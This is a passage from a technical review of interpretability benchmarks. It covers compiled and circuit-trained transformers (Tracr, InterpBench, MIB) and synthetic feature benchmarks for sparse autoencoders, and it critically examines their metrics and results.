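frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr turns such a program into weights in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph with one node per operation.
2. It works out which values each node can take. This is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are both limited.
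3. It translates each node separately, using a library of hand-built MLP and attention blocks. An MLP block for letters, for instance, is a lookup table.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers. Attention and MLP layers have to alternate, and each block must come after the blocks it depends on.
5. It lays out the residual stream, the list of numbers at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each variable gets its own directions there, at right angles to all the others, and keeps them throughout the network.
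6. It writes out the weight matrices.

For the fraction program, the residual stream has 14 numbers per position. Twelve describe the input, including the letter and its position, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The program needs an MLP layer followed by an attention layer, but Tracr's models always start with attention and end with an MLP, so the compiled model has four layers, and the first and last do nothing.

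Once the working MLP layer has marked each "x" with a 1, the attention head gives a score of 1 to each position up to the current one and 0 to later positions. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100 before the softmax, the function that turns them into weights adding up to 1. Later positions therefore get almost no weight, and the others get equal weights. At the "c" in "xacx", the head gives a weight of 1/3 to each of the first three positions, whose marks are 1, 0 and 0, so it writes 1/3.

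| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | x | a | c | x |
| Mark written by the MLP layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions the head averages | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The circuit has four connections. The input supplies the letters to the MLP layer and the positions to the attention head. The MLP layer passes its marks to the head, and the head passes the fraction to the output.

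### How compiled models differ from trained ones

Most weights and activations in a compiled model are zero, and no part of it computes anything unrelated to the program. Printing the residual stream for a few inputs would probably be enough to guess what the fraction model does. Its attention is also all-or-nothing, whereas circuits in language models often only make some words slightly more or less likely, a kind of computation RASP can't express.

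Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by compressing them. They added one matrix W that maps the residual stream to fewer dimensions. Every layer reads and writes through W, and training changes only W. The training loss combines the error in the final output with the difference between each layer's output and the same layer's output in the original model.

The fraction model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. In a version with 8, the important variables mostly kept a dimension each, the letters other than "x" disappeared, and the positions shared overlapping directions. This overlap, known as superposition, also seems to occur among features in trained networks. The compressed sorting model no longer matched the original diagram exactly, and the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original model's was only about 0.8.

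Compression also leaves part of the problem unsolved. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that any component that was entirely zero before compression remains so afterwards. A circuit discovery method can easily rule out such a component, which is rarely possible in a trained network.

### Training a transformer around a circuit

Gupta and colleagues instead train an ordinary transformer, starting from random weights, to compute its answer the way the program does. Their method uses interchange interventions, in which the experimenter runs the model on one input (the base) but replaces a chosen component's activations with those from another input (the source).

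If the base is "xacx" and the source is "cxxx", swapping the marks for "x" makes the head average the marks 0, 1, 1, 1, so the program predicts the outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. If the builders assigned the marks to an MLP layer of the transformer, swapping that layer's activations should produce the same outputs.

Write Int(M, b, s, V) for the output of model M on base b when component V takes its activations from source s. Let P be the program, T the transformer, and y the correct output for b. Training uses three loss terms, each summed over many pairs of inputs:

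- Interchange loss: Loss(Int(P, b, s, V), Int(T, b, s, V′)), where V is a variable in the program and V′ is the component assigned to it
- Strictness loss: Loss(y, Int(T, b, s, U)), where U is a component outside the circuit
- Behaviour loss: Loss(y, T(b)), which is the ordinary error without any swap

Earlier work had used the first and last terms. These terms do not prevent components outside the circuit from affecting the answer, because training with them never intervenes on those components. Gupta and colleagues found that this often happened in models trained this way, so they added the strictness loss, which penalises any change in the output when a component outside the circuit is swapped. They call this method strict interchange intervention training.

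The benchmark, InterpBench, has 86 models. 85 of them implement RASP programs, 26 written by GPT-4 and 59 from an existing collection. The other implements a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) that researchers had worked out by hand in GPT-2, an early language model. In this task, the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the name that appeared only once.

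Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the program models to compare circuit finders. They trained the models until every swap on the validation data had the intended result. On separate tests, swapping any one component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of outputs, and almost none in most tasks.

### How natural the trained circuits are

The direct evidence about weights comes from one weight matrix in models for the fraction task. Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of values in this matrix with the distribution in a transformer trained on the same task without constraints. The KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.16 for the InterpBench model and 6.87 for the compiled one. But this comparison ignores where each weight is, so two networks with similar distributions can be organised completely differently.

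The InterpBench paper also compares how models behave during circuit discovery. It runs ACDC, a circuit finder, with different settings, disables everything ACDC rejects, and measures the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with results for unconstrained models was 0.80 for InterpBench models and 0.57 for compiled models. The paper describes the activations as similar too, but doesn't compare them directly.

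This evidence supports the claim that InterpBench models are more natural than compiled ones. But the standard of comparison is a tiny transformer trained on one algorithmic task, so it is weak evidence that InterpBench models resemble language models. The paper's measurements on GPT-2 suggest a large difference between the two. Swapping a component of the IOI circuit that researchers found by hand changed GPT-2's answer only 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside the circuit. These averages exclude the first MLP layer, which those researchers had not studied and which nearly always changed the answer when swapped. In the InterpBench model for IOI, swapping any circuit component changed the answer at least 48% of the time, while swapping a component outside the circuit almost never did.

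GPT-2 may spread the computation over many components that can substitute for one another. A method that selects components with a large individual effect would therefore find the planted circuit much more easily than GPT-2's. The hand-found circuit could also be incomplete, which would explain why some components outside it had larger effects than some inside it.

### Scoring edge by edge

A circuit finder usually gives each connection, or edge, an importance score. The builders know which edges belong to the planted circuit, so they can compute a ROC-AUC by comparing the scores of edges in the circuit with the scores of edges outside it, as TrojAI did with trojaned and clean models.

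The compiled fraction model makes a convenient example. Without its idle last layer, it has five nodes: the input, the idle first attention layer, the MLP layer, the working attention head and the output. Each node can pass information to any later one, which gives ten possible edges. Suppose a finder assigns these invented scores:

| Edge | Score | In the circuit? |
|---|---|---|
| Head → output | 0.95 | Yes |
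| MLP → head | 0.90 | Yes |
| Input → MLP | 0.70 | Yes |
| Input → output | 0.40 | No |
| MLP → output | 0.30 | No |
| Input → head | 0.20 | Yes |
| Input → idle layer | 0.10 | No |
| Idle layer → head | 0.05 | No |
| Idle layer → MLP | 0.02 | No |
| Idle layer → output | 0.01 | No |

Pairing each of the 4 edges inside the circuit with each of the 6 outside it gives 24 pairs. The top three edges are in the circuit and score higher than all 6 outside edges, which accounts for 18 pairs. The edge from the input to the head scores higher than 4 of the 6, so the ROC-AUC is 22/24, or 0.92. Keeping only edges that score above 0.5 finds three of the four circuit edges with no false positives. A threshold low enough to include the fourth also lets in two false positives.

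That fourth edge carries the positions, and a finder that swaps activations between inputs of equal length can't detect it. Both inputs have the same positions, so the swap changes nothing. Even a finder that measured every swap perfectly would give this edge a score of 0, tied with the six unused edges, and would therefore get 21/24, or 0.875.

Some finders return nodes instead of edges. Gupta and colleagues convert the nodes to edges by including every edge that connects two of them. In the example, a finder that picked exactly the right nodes would then include all four true edges, but also two false ones, from the input to the output and from the MLP layer to the output. The conversion alone would lower its ROC-AUC to 0.83.

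### Results on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues compared five finders of three kinds:

- ACDC works backwards from the output. It replaces what each edge carries and cuts the edge if the output barely changes.
- Subnetwork probing learns which parts to keep by gradient descent, with a penalty for keeping too many. One version selects nodes and another selects edges.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of all edges at once, by multiplying the difference between the activations on two inputs by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to a small change. A variant, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

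The table compares ACDC with each of the other methods on the 16 models. The middle column gives the probability that a randomly chosen ROC-AUC for ACDC is higher than a randomly chosen one for the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Other method | Probability that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.541 | 0.028 |
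| EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 |
| EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 |

ACDC clearly beat plain EAP and the node version of subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison on circuits found by hand had not separated ACDC from subnetwork probing, so the planted circuits provided new evidence of a difference, although the conversion from nodes to edges may account for part of it. Gupta and colleagues also call ACDC substantially better than the edge version of subnetwork probing. That is hard to reconcile with a probability of 0.541, which is closer to 0.5 than the probability for EAP-IG, a method they consider as good as ACDC.

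The poor result for plain EAP may be a side effect of how the InterpBench models were trained. InterpBench reports that their gradients are very small, possibly because training continued until every swap worked perfectly. When a gradient is small, a tiny change to the activation has little effect, but a complete swap can still have a large one. EAP would miss this because it uses the gradient at a single point, while EAP-IG also samples points along the way to the full swap.

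The paper presents the benchmark as a worst case, on the grounds that a method that fails on such small models will also fail on the largest language models. This doesn't follow for EAP if it failed because the gradients were small, since an ordinary language model may have larger ones.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested circuit finders mainly on real language models, including GPT-2, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1. The tasks were IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Nobody knows the true circuits for these, so the benchmark measures *faithfulness*, which is how much of the model's behaviour remains when everything outside the proposed circuit takes its activations from a different input:

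f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m measures how much higher the model scores the right answer than the answer that fits the other input. N is the full network, C is the proposed circuit, and ∅ is the network with every component swapped. If m is 4 for N, 3 for C and 0 for ∅, faithfulness is 0.75.

A larger circuit usually scores higher, so Mueller and colleagues test each method at many circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. Their *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between this curve and the line at 1, so 0 is best. A second metric, the area under the curve, is higher for circuits that do the task well. It can exceed 1, and one method reached 3.20 on IOI because its circuits favored the right answer far more strongly than the whole model did. Such a circuit may be useful, but it can't accurately describe what the model does.

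CMD doesn't reward small circuits much. A random circuit has almost no faithfulness with half the edges and full faithfulness with all of them, which gives a CMD of about 0.75, the value Mueller and colleagues report. By the same arithmetic, if faithfulness stays between 0 and 1, a discovery method that needs 2% of the edges to reproduce the behaviour scores at most 0.02 worse than one that needs almost none.

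They also trained one model with a planted IOI circuit, following InterpBench, and scored circuit discovery on it by ROC-AUC over edges. The table lists these scores beside the CMD on the same task in two real models.

| Method | Planted circuit (ROC-AUC) | GPT-2 (CMD) | Qwen-2.5 (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, replacing with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
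| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, swapping inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact swap of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Plain EAP does about as well as EAP-IG on this planted circuit, so its weakness on InterpBench's 16 models does not extend to every model trained this way. This test uses only one planted model, and the differences among the top five could easily change with another.

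The two kinds of score rank some methods differently. On GPT-2, EAP looks much worse when it estimates the effect of replacing activations with averages than when it estimates the effect of swapping inputs, but on the planted circuit it does slightly better with averages. One reason may be that the faithfulness test also swaps inputs, which, as Mueller and colleagues note, gives an advantage to methods that search the same way. Scoring against an edge list gives no such advantage, although the planted model's training also used swaps.

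The most surprising result comes from the exact method, which measures the effect of every edge instead of estimating it. It scores best on GPT-2 but worse than random on the planted circuit, with 0.28 against 0.5 for random. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it was given too few examples, because it is slow, and that testing edges one at a time misses their combined effects. Something more systematic may be involved, since the score is so far below random that reversing the ranking would give 0.72.

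Later in 2025, a public competition invited researchers to beat these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. One team averaged the scores from several methods. Another re-estimated the edge scores on resampled data and discarded edges whose effect kept changing sign.

The improvements in CMD were small and uneven. A combination of four finders lowered it from 0.05 to 0.04 on multiple-choice questions in Qwen, but scored 0.02 on IOI in the same model, where the best earlier method scored 0.01. The team that discarded unstable edges matched or beat the earlier methods listed in four of its nine cases. Its worst result relative to them was on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where it scored 0.45 and plain EAP scored 0.09. The results include no planted-circuit scores for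 the new methods, so they don't show whether the new circuits contain more of the right edges.

#### Locating a single variable

MIB's second track tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular quantity. The researchers write down an algorithm that the model might be using, such as adding two-digit numbers by carrying the one. A method then outputs candidate directions in the activations for the carry. The researchers run the model on 17 + 25 and replace the activations along those directions with their values from 30 + 47, where there is no carry. If the directions do hold the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

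For the carry in Llama-3.1, the best method was distributed alignment search, which uses the proposed algorithm to learn the directions. It passed this test 65% of the time at its best layer. Latents from sparse autoencoders reached 55%, slightly below the 58% for the plain dimensions of the activations. Planted features would allow a more direct test of sparse autoencoders.

The 65% result is hard to interpret, because the method may have missed the carry or the model may not add this way. Training has made an InterpBench model respond to swaps of its assigned components as the program predicts, so a poor result there would clearly be due to the method.

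### More than one circuit can be right

Edge-level scoring assumes that there is one correct circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) challenge the assumption that a behaviour has a unique explanation. They trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

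They ran each part of this network with everything else deleted and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then checked which logic gates each unit could be computing. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

A network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues took these two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of units that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm, so starting from the algorithm did not determine which one the network used.

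As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. A search of the last few layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones found 3,209 working circuits.

These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. The circuits did not have to be minimal, so adding an idle connection to a working circuit probably makes it count as another circuit. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either.

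A circuit-finding method could therefore return a circuit that reproduces the behaviour perfectly and still get a low score on a benchmark because it isn't the planted one. The obvious reply is that the builders wrote the weights or trained the model so that one particular circuit produces the behaviour.

### Whether planting settles the matter

The reply is strongest for compiled models. In the fraction model, deleting any of the four true edges makes the output wrong, and the other edges have no effect on it. Every working circuit must therefore contain the planted one, so a discovery method that omits a true edge has made a mistake.

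Even this depends on how an edge is removed. If removal swaps in activations from another input of the same length, the other three edges work perfectly without the one that carries the positions. A circuit finder that returns only those three is correct under this kind of removal but misses one of the four planted edges.

Strict training is meant to give InterpBench models a similar guarantee. Méloux and colleagues suggest that anyone who excludes a component from an explanation should have to show that it has no causal effect, and the strictness loss trains models so that excluded components have none. But Gupta and colleagues' measurements show three gaps.

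Some components in the planted circuit do nothing. In one task, the model only has to return its input, and swapping at least one of the components assigned to the circuit had an effect of 0.00 on the model's output. A circuit discovery method that correctly left out such a component would lose points.

Some components outside the circuit matter when the experimenter sets their activations to zero instead of swapping them. In a task about opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median outside component changed 75% of the outputs, while swapping it changed almost none. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, but point out that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. Zeroing removes any constant amount that a component adds to every answer, while swapping leaves it in place.

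The planted circuit also doesn't always work alone. In the trained version of the fraction task, Gupta and colleagues replaced all the components outside the circuit with their average activations at once. Almost none of the outputs were within 0.05 of the correct fraction, and 84% were within 0.25, which is a wide margin for a number between 0 and 1. On the classification tasks, accuracy after the same replacement ranged from 63% to 100%.

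Part of the drop may occur because so many changes put the model in an unfamiliar state. But components outside the circuit may also be redundant, so that swapping any one of them has no effect while removing all of them does. The original training couldn't discourage this because it swapped only one such component at a time. For the 69 models added later, Gupta and colleagues tried to prevent it by swapping a random subset of these components together, on average half of them. The published comparison of circuit finders uses the 16 older models.

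Planting a circuit narrows down the possible answers, but only for the interventions used in training. A discovery method that tests components by swapping them one at a time uses nearly the same definition of a circuit as the builders, so most of its mismatches are probably real errors. A method that zeroes activations or removes many components together may disagree with the planted circuit because it has detected something the labels leave out.

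The builders can check such cases because they have the model. If a finder leaves out a planted edge or adds another one, they can swap what that edge carries and see whether the output changes. For an added edge, they can also run the finder's whole circuit alone to see whether it reproduces the behaviour better than the planted circuit does. In the fraction task, the planted circuit does so badly alone that a finder's circuit could well reproduce the behaviour better and still have the lower ROC-AUC.

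## Scoring feature discovery on activations with known features

Circuit benchmarks test whether a method finds the right components and connections. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find features, but nobody has a list of the true features of any language model, so they often score the autoencoders by reconstruction error instead.

The synthetic remedy does without the language model. The builders proceed as follows:

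1. Draw random unit vectors d₁, d₂, … d_N, usually many more than the space has dimensions. These are the true features.
2. For each sample, switch on a few features at random and give each a strength cᵢ.
3. Add them up to get an artificial activation h = Σ cᵢdᵢ.
4. Train an autoencoder on millions of these sums, without access to the vectors.
5. Compare its latents with the vectors.

The builders can check both halves of an autoencoder. The encoder determines which latents are active on an input, and the decoder stores a direction w_j for each latent *j* and adds it to the reconstruction when that latent is active.

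### Reconstruction, direction and firing

The usual score for reconstruction is

explained variance = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and E is the average over samples. A perfect autoencoder scores 1, and one that always outputs the average scores 0. Researchers can compute this on a real language model too. The other two scores require the true features.

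The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) compares directions. With L latents and N features,

MCC = 1/min(L, N) × Σ |w_j · dᵢ|

where the sum runs over matched pairs of latents and features. All the vectors have length 1, so each product is the cosine of the angle between a latent and its feature. The matching is one-to-one, and an algorithm chooses it to make the sum as large as possible. Without this rule, ten latents that all point at the same feature would count as ten successes.

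The F1 score measures how well each latent's firings match the appearances of a feature. Each latent is paired with the feature closest to it in direction, and this time two latents may share a feature. Precision P is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is present, and recall R is the share of the feature's appearances in which the latent fires. Each latent's F1 is 2PR/(P + R), and the final score is the average over all latents.

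### An example with three features

Take three features A, B and C at right angles in three dimensions. Suppose every sample contains exactly two of them, each with strength 1, and all three pairs are equally common. The only activations are then (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1).

An autoencoder could learn one latent per feature, or one latent per pair of features, with directions (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, 0, 1)/√2 and (0, 1, 1)/√2. In the second case, a single latent with activation √2 reconstructs each sample exactly.

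| | One latent per feature | One latent per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 1 | 1 |
| Active latents per sample | 2 | 1 |
| Sparsity penalty, ‖f(h)‖₁ | 2 | 1.41 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.71 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 |

The latent for A and B fires on a third of the samples, while A is present in two thirds, so as a detector of A it has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. None of the latents is a true feature. The MCC of 0.71 is weak evidence of recovery, because in three dimensions any direction has a cosine of at least 0.58 with the nearest of three perpendicular axes. Longer training wouldn't help, because both solutions reconstruct the samples perfectly and the wrong one has the smaller penalty.

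The example relies on features that appear in pairs, but the problem also arises when features are so rare that they almost always appear alone. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case. With more latents than features, the reconstruction error in the paper's approximation can reach zero in many ways, including some in which no latent matches any feature.

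### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Most earlier synthetic tests had about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas autoencoders for language models often have at least 32 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore drew 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and switched on 20 per sample on average. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and set it to use 20 at a time, so it had the right numbers from the start. They tested four types:

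- TopK keeps the *k* most active latents for every input and sets the others to zero.
- BatchTopK makes this selection over a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets activity below it to zero.
- Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries. The first few latents have to rebuild the activation as well as they can alone, which pushes general features to the front.

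When all 3,200 features fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The other three types recovered almost none, with BatchTopK finding only 3, yet their explained variances were 0.67 to 0.73 across this test and the next.

TopK's success shows that the data contain enough information to find the features, so missing information does not explain the failures. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on how many features can be active on each input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

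In the second test, the firing rates ranged from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 300,000. All four types reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. A feature that appears once in 300,000 samples contributes almost nothing to the total variance, so an autoencoder can miss it with almost no drop in explained variance.

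The explained variance of 0.67, which Korznikov and colleagues describe as reasonably strong, is below the 0.81 to 0.89 their own autoencoders reached on real language models, so a practitioner might well have noticed that something was wrong. The features also overlap heavily, which may make the test harder than a real model would be. With so many random vectors in 100 dimensions, the cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages roughly 0.36. The test does establish that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations moderately well while recovering almost none of the features.

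### Random baselines on real language models

Real models have no known list of true features, but researchers can check whether an autoencoder scores better than one whose training was restricted. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on two open language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with one of three restrictions. They froze the decoder directions at random values, froze the encoder at random values, or kept each decoder direction's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

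They then ran standard tests. *Sparse probing* picks the latent that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately a classifier can tell them apart using only that latent. *Causal editing* replaces, for example, the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The table gives results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

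| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A fourth test measures how well a latent can be described in words. One language model writes a description from texts that activate the latent, and another uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained version and 88% of the time for the one kept near its random start.

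Fully trained autoencoders did significantly better than the baselines in 30 of 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the two perform equally well is therefore somewhat generous to the baselines.

The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the starting one. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner control, though the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire. This baseline does much worse at causal editing.

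Chanin (2026) used a harsher control in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, randomising both halves of an autoencoder for the same layer and keeping only the average number of active latents. The causal editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and the accuracy of predictions from descriptions fell from 0.79 to 0.69. Probing with five latents still scored 0.74, compared with 0.86 for the original. The tests can therefore distinguish a trained autoencoder from one that has learned nothing, but a probing score of 0.74 means little without the random score for comparison.

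TopK's advantage on synthetic data did not appear on Gemma, where its frozen versions were again competitive. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that the advantage was an artefact of the synthetic setup. But they also argue that these tests can't establish whether an autoencoder has found the true features, which would mean the tests can't show that TopK failed to find them.

### SynthSAEBench

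Independent features with random directions are a crude model of language. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and several properties meant to imitate a language model:

- **Unequal frequency.** A few features fire on up to 40% of samples and most fire rarely, following the kind of curve that describes word frequencies.
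- **Hierarchy.** 10,880 of the features form 128 family trees. "Golden retriever" can fire only when "dog" does, and "dog" only when "animal" does.
- **Exclusion.** Siblings in a tree never fire together, as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.
- **Correlation.** Some features tend to fire together even though neither depends on the other.
- **Overlap.** The average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

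An average of 34 features fire per sample. The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because the same is presumably true of autoencoders trained on real models. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single modern processor, so researchers can easily repeat runs.

#### Which architectures did best

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five types of sparse autoencoder, with five training runs at each of several sparsity levels. Matryoshka had the best MCC and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, but its reconstructions were poor. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed similarly. The simplest type, which penalizes ‖f(h)‖₁, generally did worse than Matryoshka but had the best MCC when the strength of each feature varied widely from sample to sample.

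Matching Pursuit had the best explained variance but poor MCC and F1. It picks latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits what the earlier ones left unexplained. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that features overlapped more, its reconstructions got better while its MCC and F1 got worse. The other types reconstructed less well under the same change. Matching Pursuit apparently uses accidental overlaps between features to fit the activations.

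The ranking of architectures depends on more than the data. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, TopK came first and Matryoshka last. They scored the average cosine between each feature and its nearest latent, without one-to-one matching, and kept the training settings from their own experiment. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not included plain TopK, and they had given Matryoshka an extra loss term to revive latents that had stopped firing. Neither result justifies a general claim about which architecture finds features best.

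#### Resemblance to real models

The benchmark reproduces several patterns researchers had already seen in language models. Matryoshka does well on tests of individual latents despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit reconstructs well but does poorly on those tests. Allowing more latents to fire raises recall and lowers precision. Ordinary classifiers trained on labelled activations also beat the latents, with an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features.

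Chanin and Garriga-Alonso infer that performance on SynthSAEBench transfers to real models. The agreement between the two is encouraging, but it consists of a few broad patterns that were known beforehand, and different causes could produce the same patterns. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly these correlate, so the benchmark's settings for these cannot be checked.

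They also call the benchmark a lower bound, because it gives autoencoders the kind of data they were designed for. Since every type still falls short, they attribute the shortfall to the autoencoders rather than to the assumption that features are directions. The results show that autoencoders fall short even when that assumption holds, but they can't show that it holds in language models, where both the autoencoders and the assumption could be at fault.

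Part of the shortfall also comes from the design, which gives an autoencoder 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. The autoencoder can then reduce its squared error by blending several features into one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this blending as the problem to solve because they expect it on real models too.

### Using planted features to test the metrics

Researchers can also use known features to check the tests they apply to real models. Chanin examined SAEBench, the standard collection of these tests, by rebuilding three of its tests for SynthSAEBench. The synthetic versions use whether a given feature is on in place of, for example, whether a text is about a doctor.

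The three are sparse probing, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR). TPP starts with classifiers for related categories, such as four professions. It switches off the latents that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more that classifier's accuracy drops than the others'. SCR trains a classifier on data in which two properties always go together, such as profession and gender. It then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears.

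Chanin trained 35 autoencoders, five types at seven sparsity levels, and ranked them by each test and by MCC. The table shows the rank correlation between each test and MCC. A value of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The tests use features among the 4,096 most frequent, which an autoencoder of this size can be expected to learn.

| Test | Latents used or switched off | Correlation with MCC |
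|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.70 |
| Sparse probing | 4 | 0.76 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 |
| TPP | 10 (standard) | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 (standard) | 0.65 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracks true quality fairly well, but its scores saturate. With 16 latents, nearly every autoencoder had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, while their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On questions that combined two or three features, scores could vary more, and the correlation between 16-latent accuracy and true quality rose above 0.8.

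At its standard setting, TPP has no relation to MCC. At the larger setting, its correlation with MCC is 0.60, but this is weak support for TPP because its correlation with F1 is −0.49. TPP also followed MCC more closely on rare features that the autoencoders were not expected to represent, which suggests that it responds to something other than good latents.

At SCR's standard setting, a perfect autoencoder that Chanin built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. SCR looks acceptable at that setting only when the perfect autoencoder is left out. With 500 latents switched off, better autoencoders tended to score worse.

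These verdicts depend partly on the synthetic model. In variants with different settings, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. But Chanin also followed autoencoders through training on Gemma-2-2B, and with 500 latents switched off, both TPP and SCR scores got worse as training went on. This result, which doesn't involve planted features, makes the case against the two tests much stronger.

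In another check, Chanin shuffled a real autoencoder's decoder directions among its latents, so that each latent fired at the right time but added the wrong vector. Sparse probing and the description test scored it the same as the original because neither uses the decoder. Sparse probing scores can therefore track MCC among normally trained autoencoders, whose encoders and decoders improve together, and still fail to show that a decoder is completely wrong. The causal editing score did fall, from 0.70 to 0.29.

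Chanin could not compare causal editing or the description test with planted features, because causal editing needs a language model to edit and the description test needs features whose meaning can be put into words.

The most reliable test overall was an extended version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5. It separated very different autoencoders well but variants of the same type poorly. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants three times each and found that only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Someone who trains each variant once and picks the one with the highest score may therefore be choosing it because of random variation between runs.

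### Whether real activations are sums of fixed directions

All these benchmarks generate activations as sparse sums of fixed directions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that language models represent concepts this way. Tang and colleagues cite several studies that found directions for particular concepts in trained networks. These findings support the hypothesis for those concepts, but they don't show that the rest of an activation has the same structure.

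Interpretable latents are weaker evidence than they seem. The baselines kept near their random initialization also had interpretable latents, and Korznikov and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders found apparent features even in untrained transformers with random weights.

An improvement on synthetic data is better evidence when it carries over to a real model. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) report such an improvement in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. Their method, BeFOND, adjusts the latents repeatedly instead of computing them in a single pass, so that once one latent has accounted for part of an activation, overlapping latents become less active. BeFOND recovered features better than standard autoencoders on SynthSAEBench and also beat them at sparse probing and causal editing on Gemma-2-2B. It assumes that activations are sums of directions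 that are either on or off, so it was likely to do well on synthetic data. The gains on Gemma are more informative, although they come from one layer of one model and from tests that only partly measure feature recovery.

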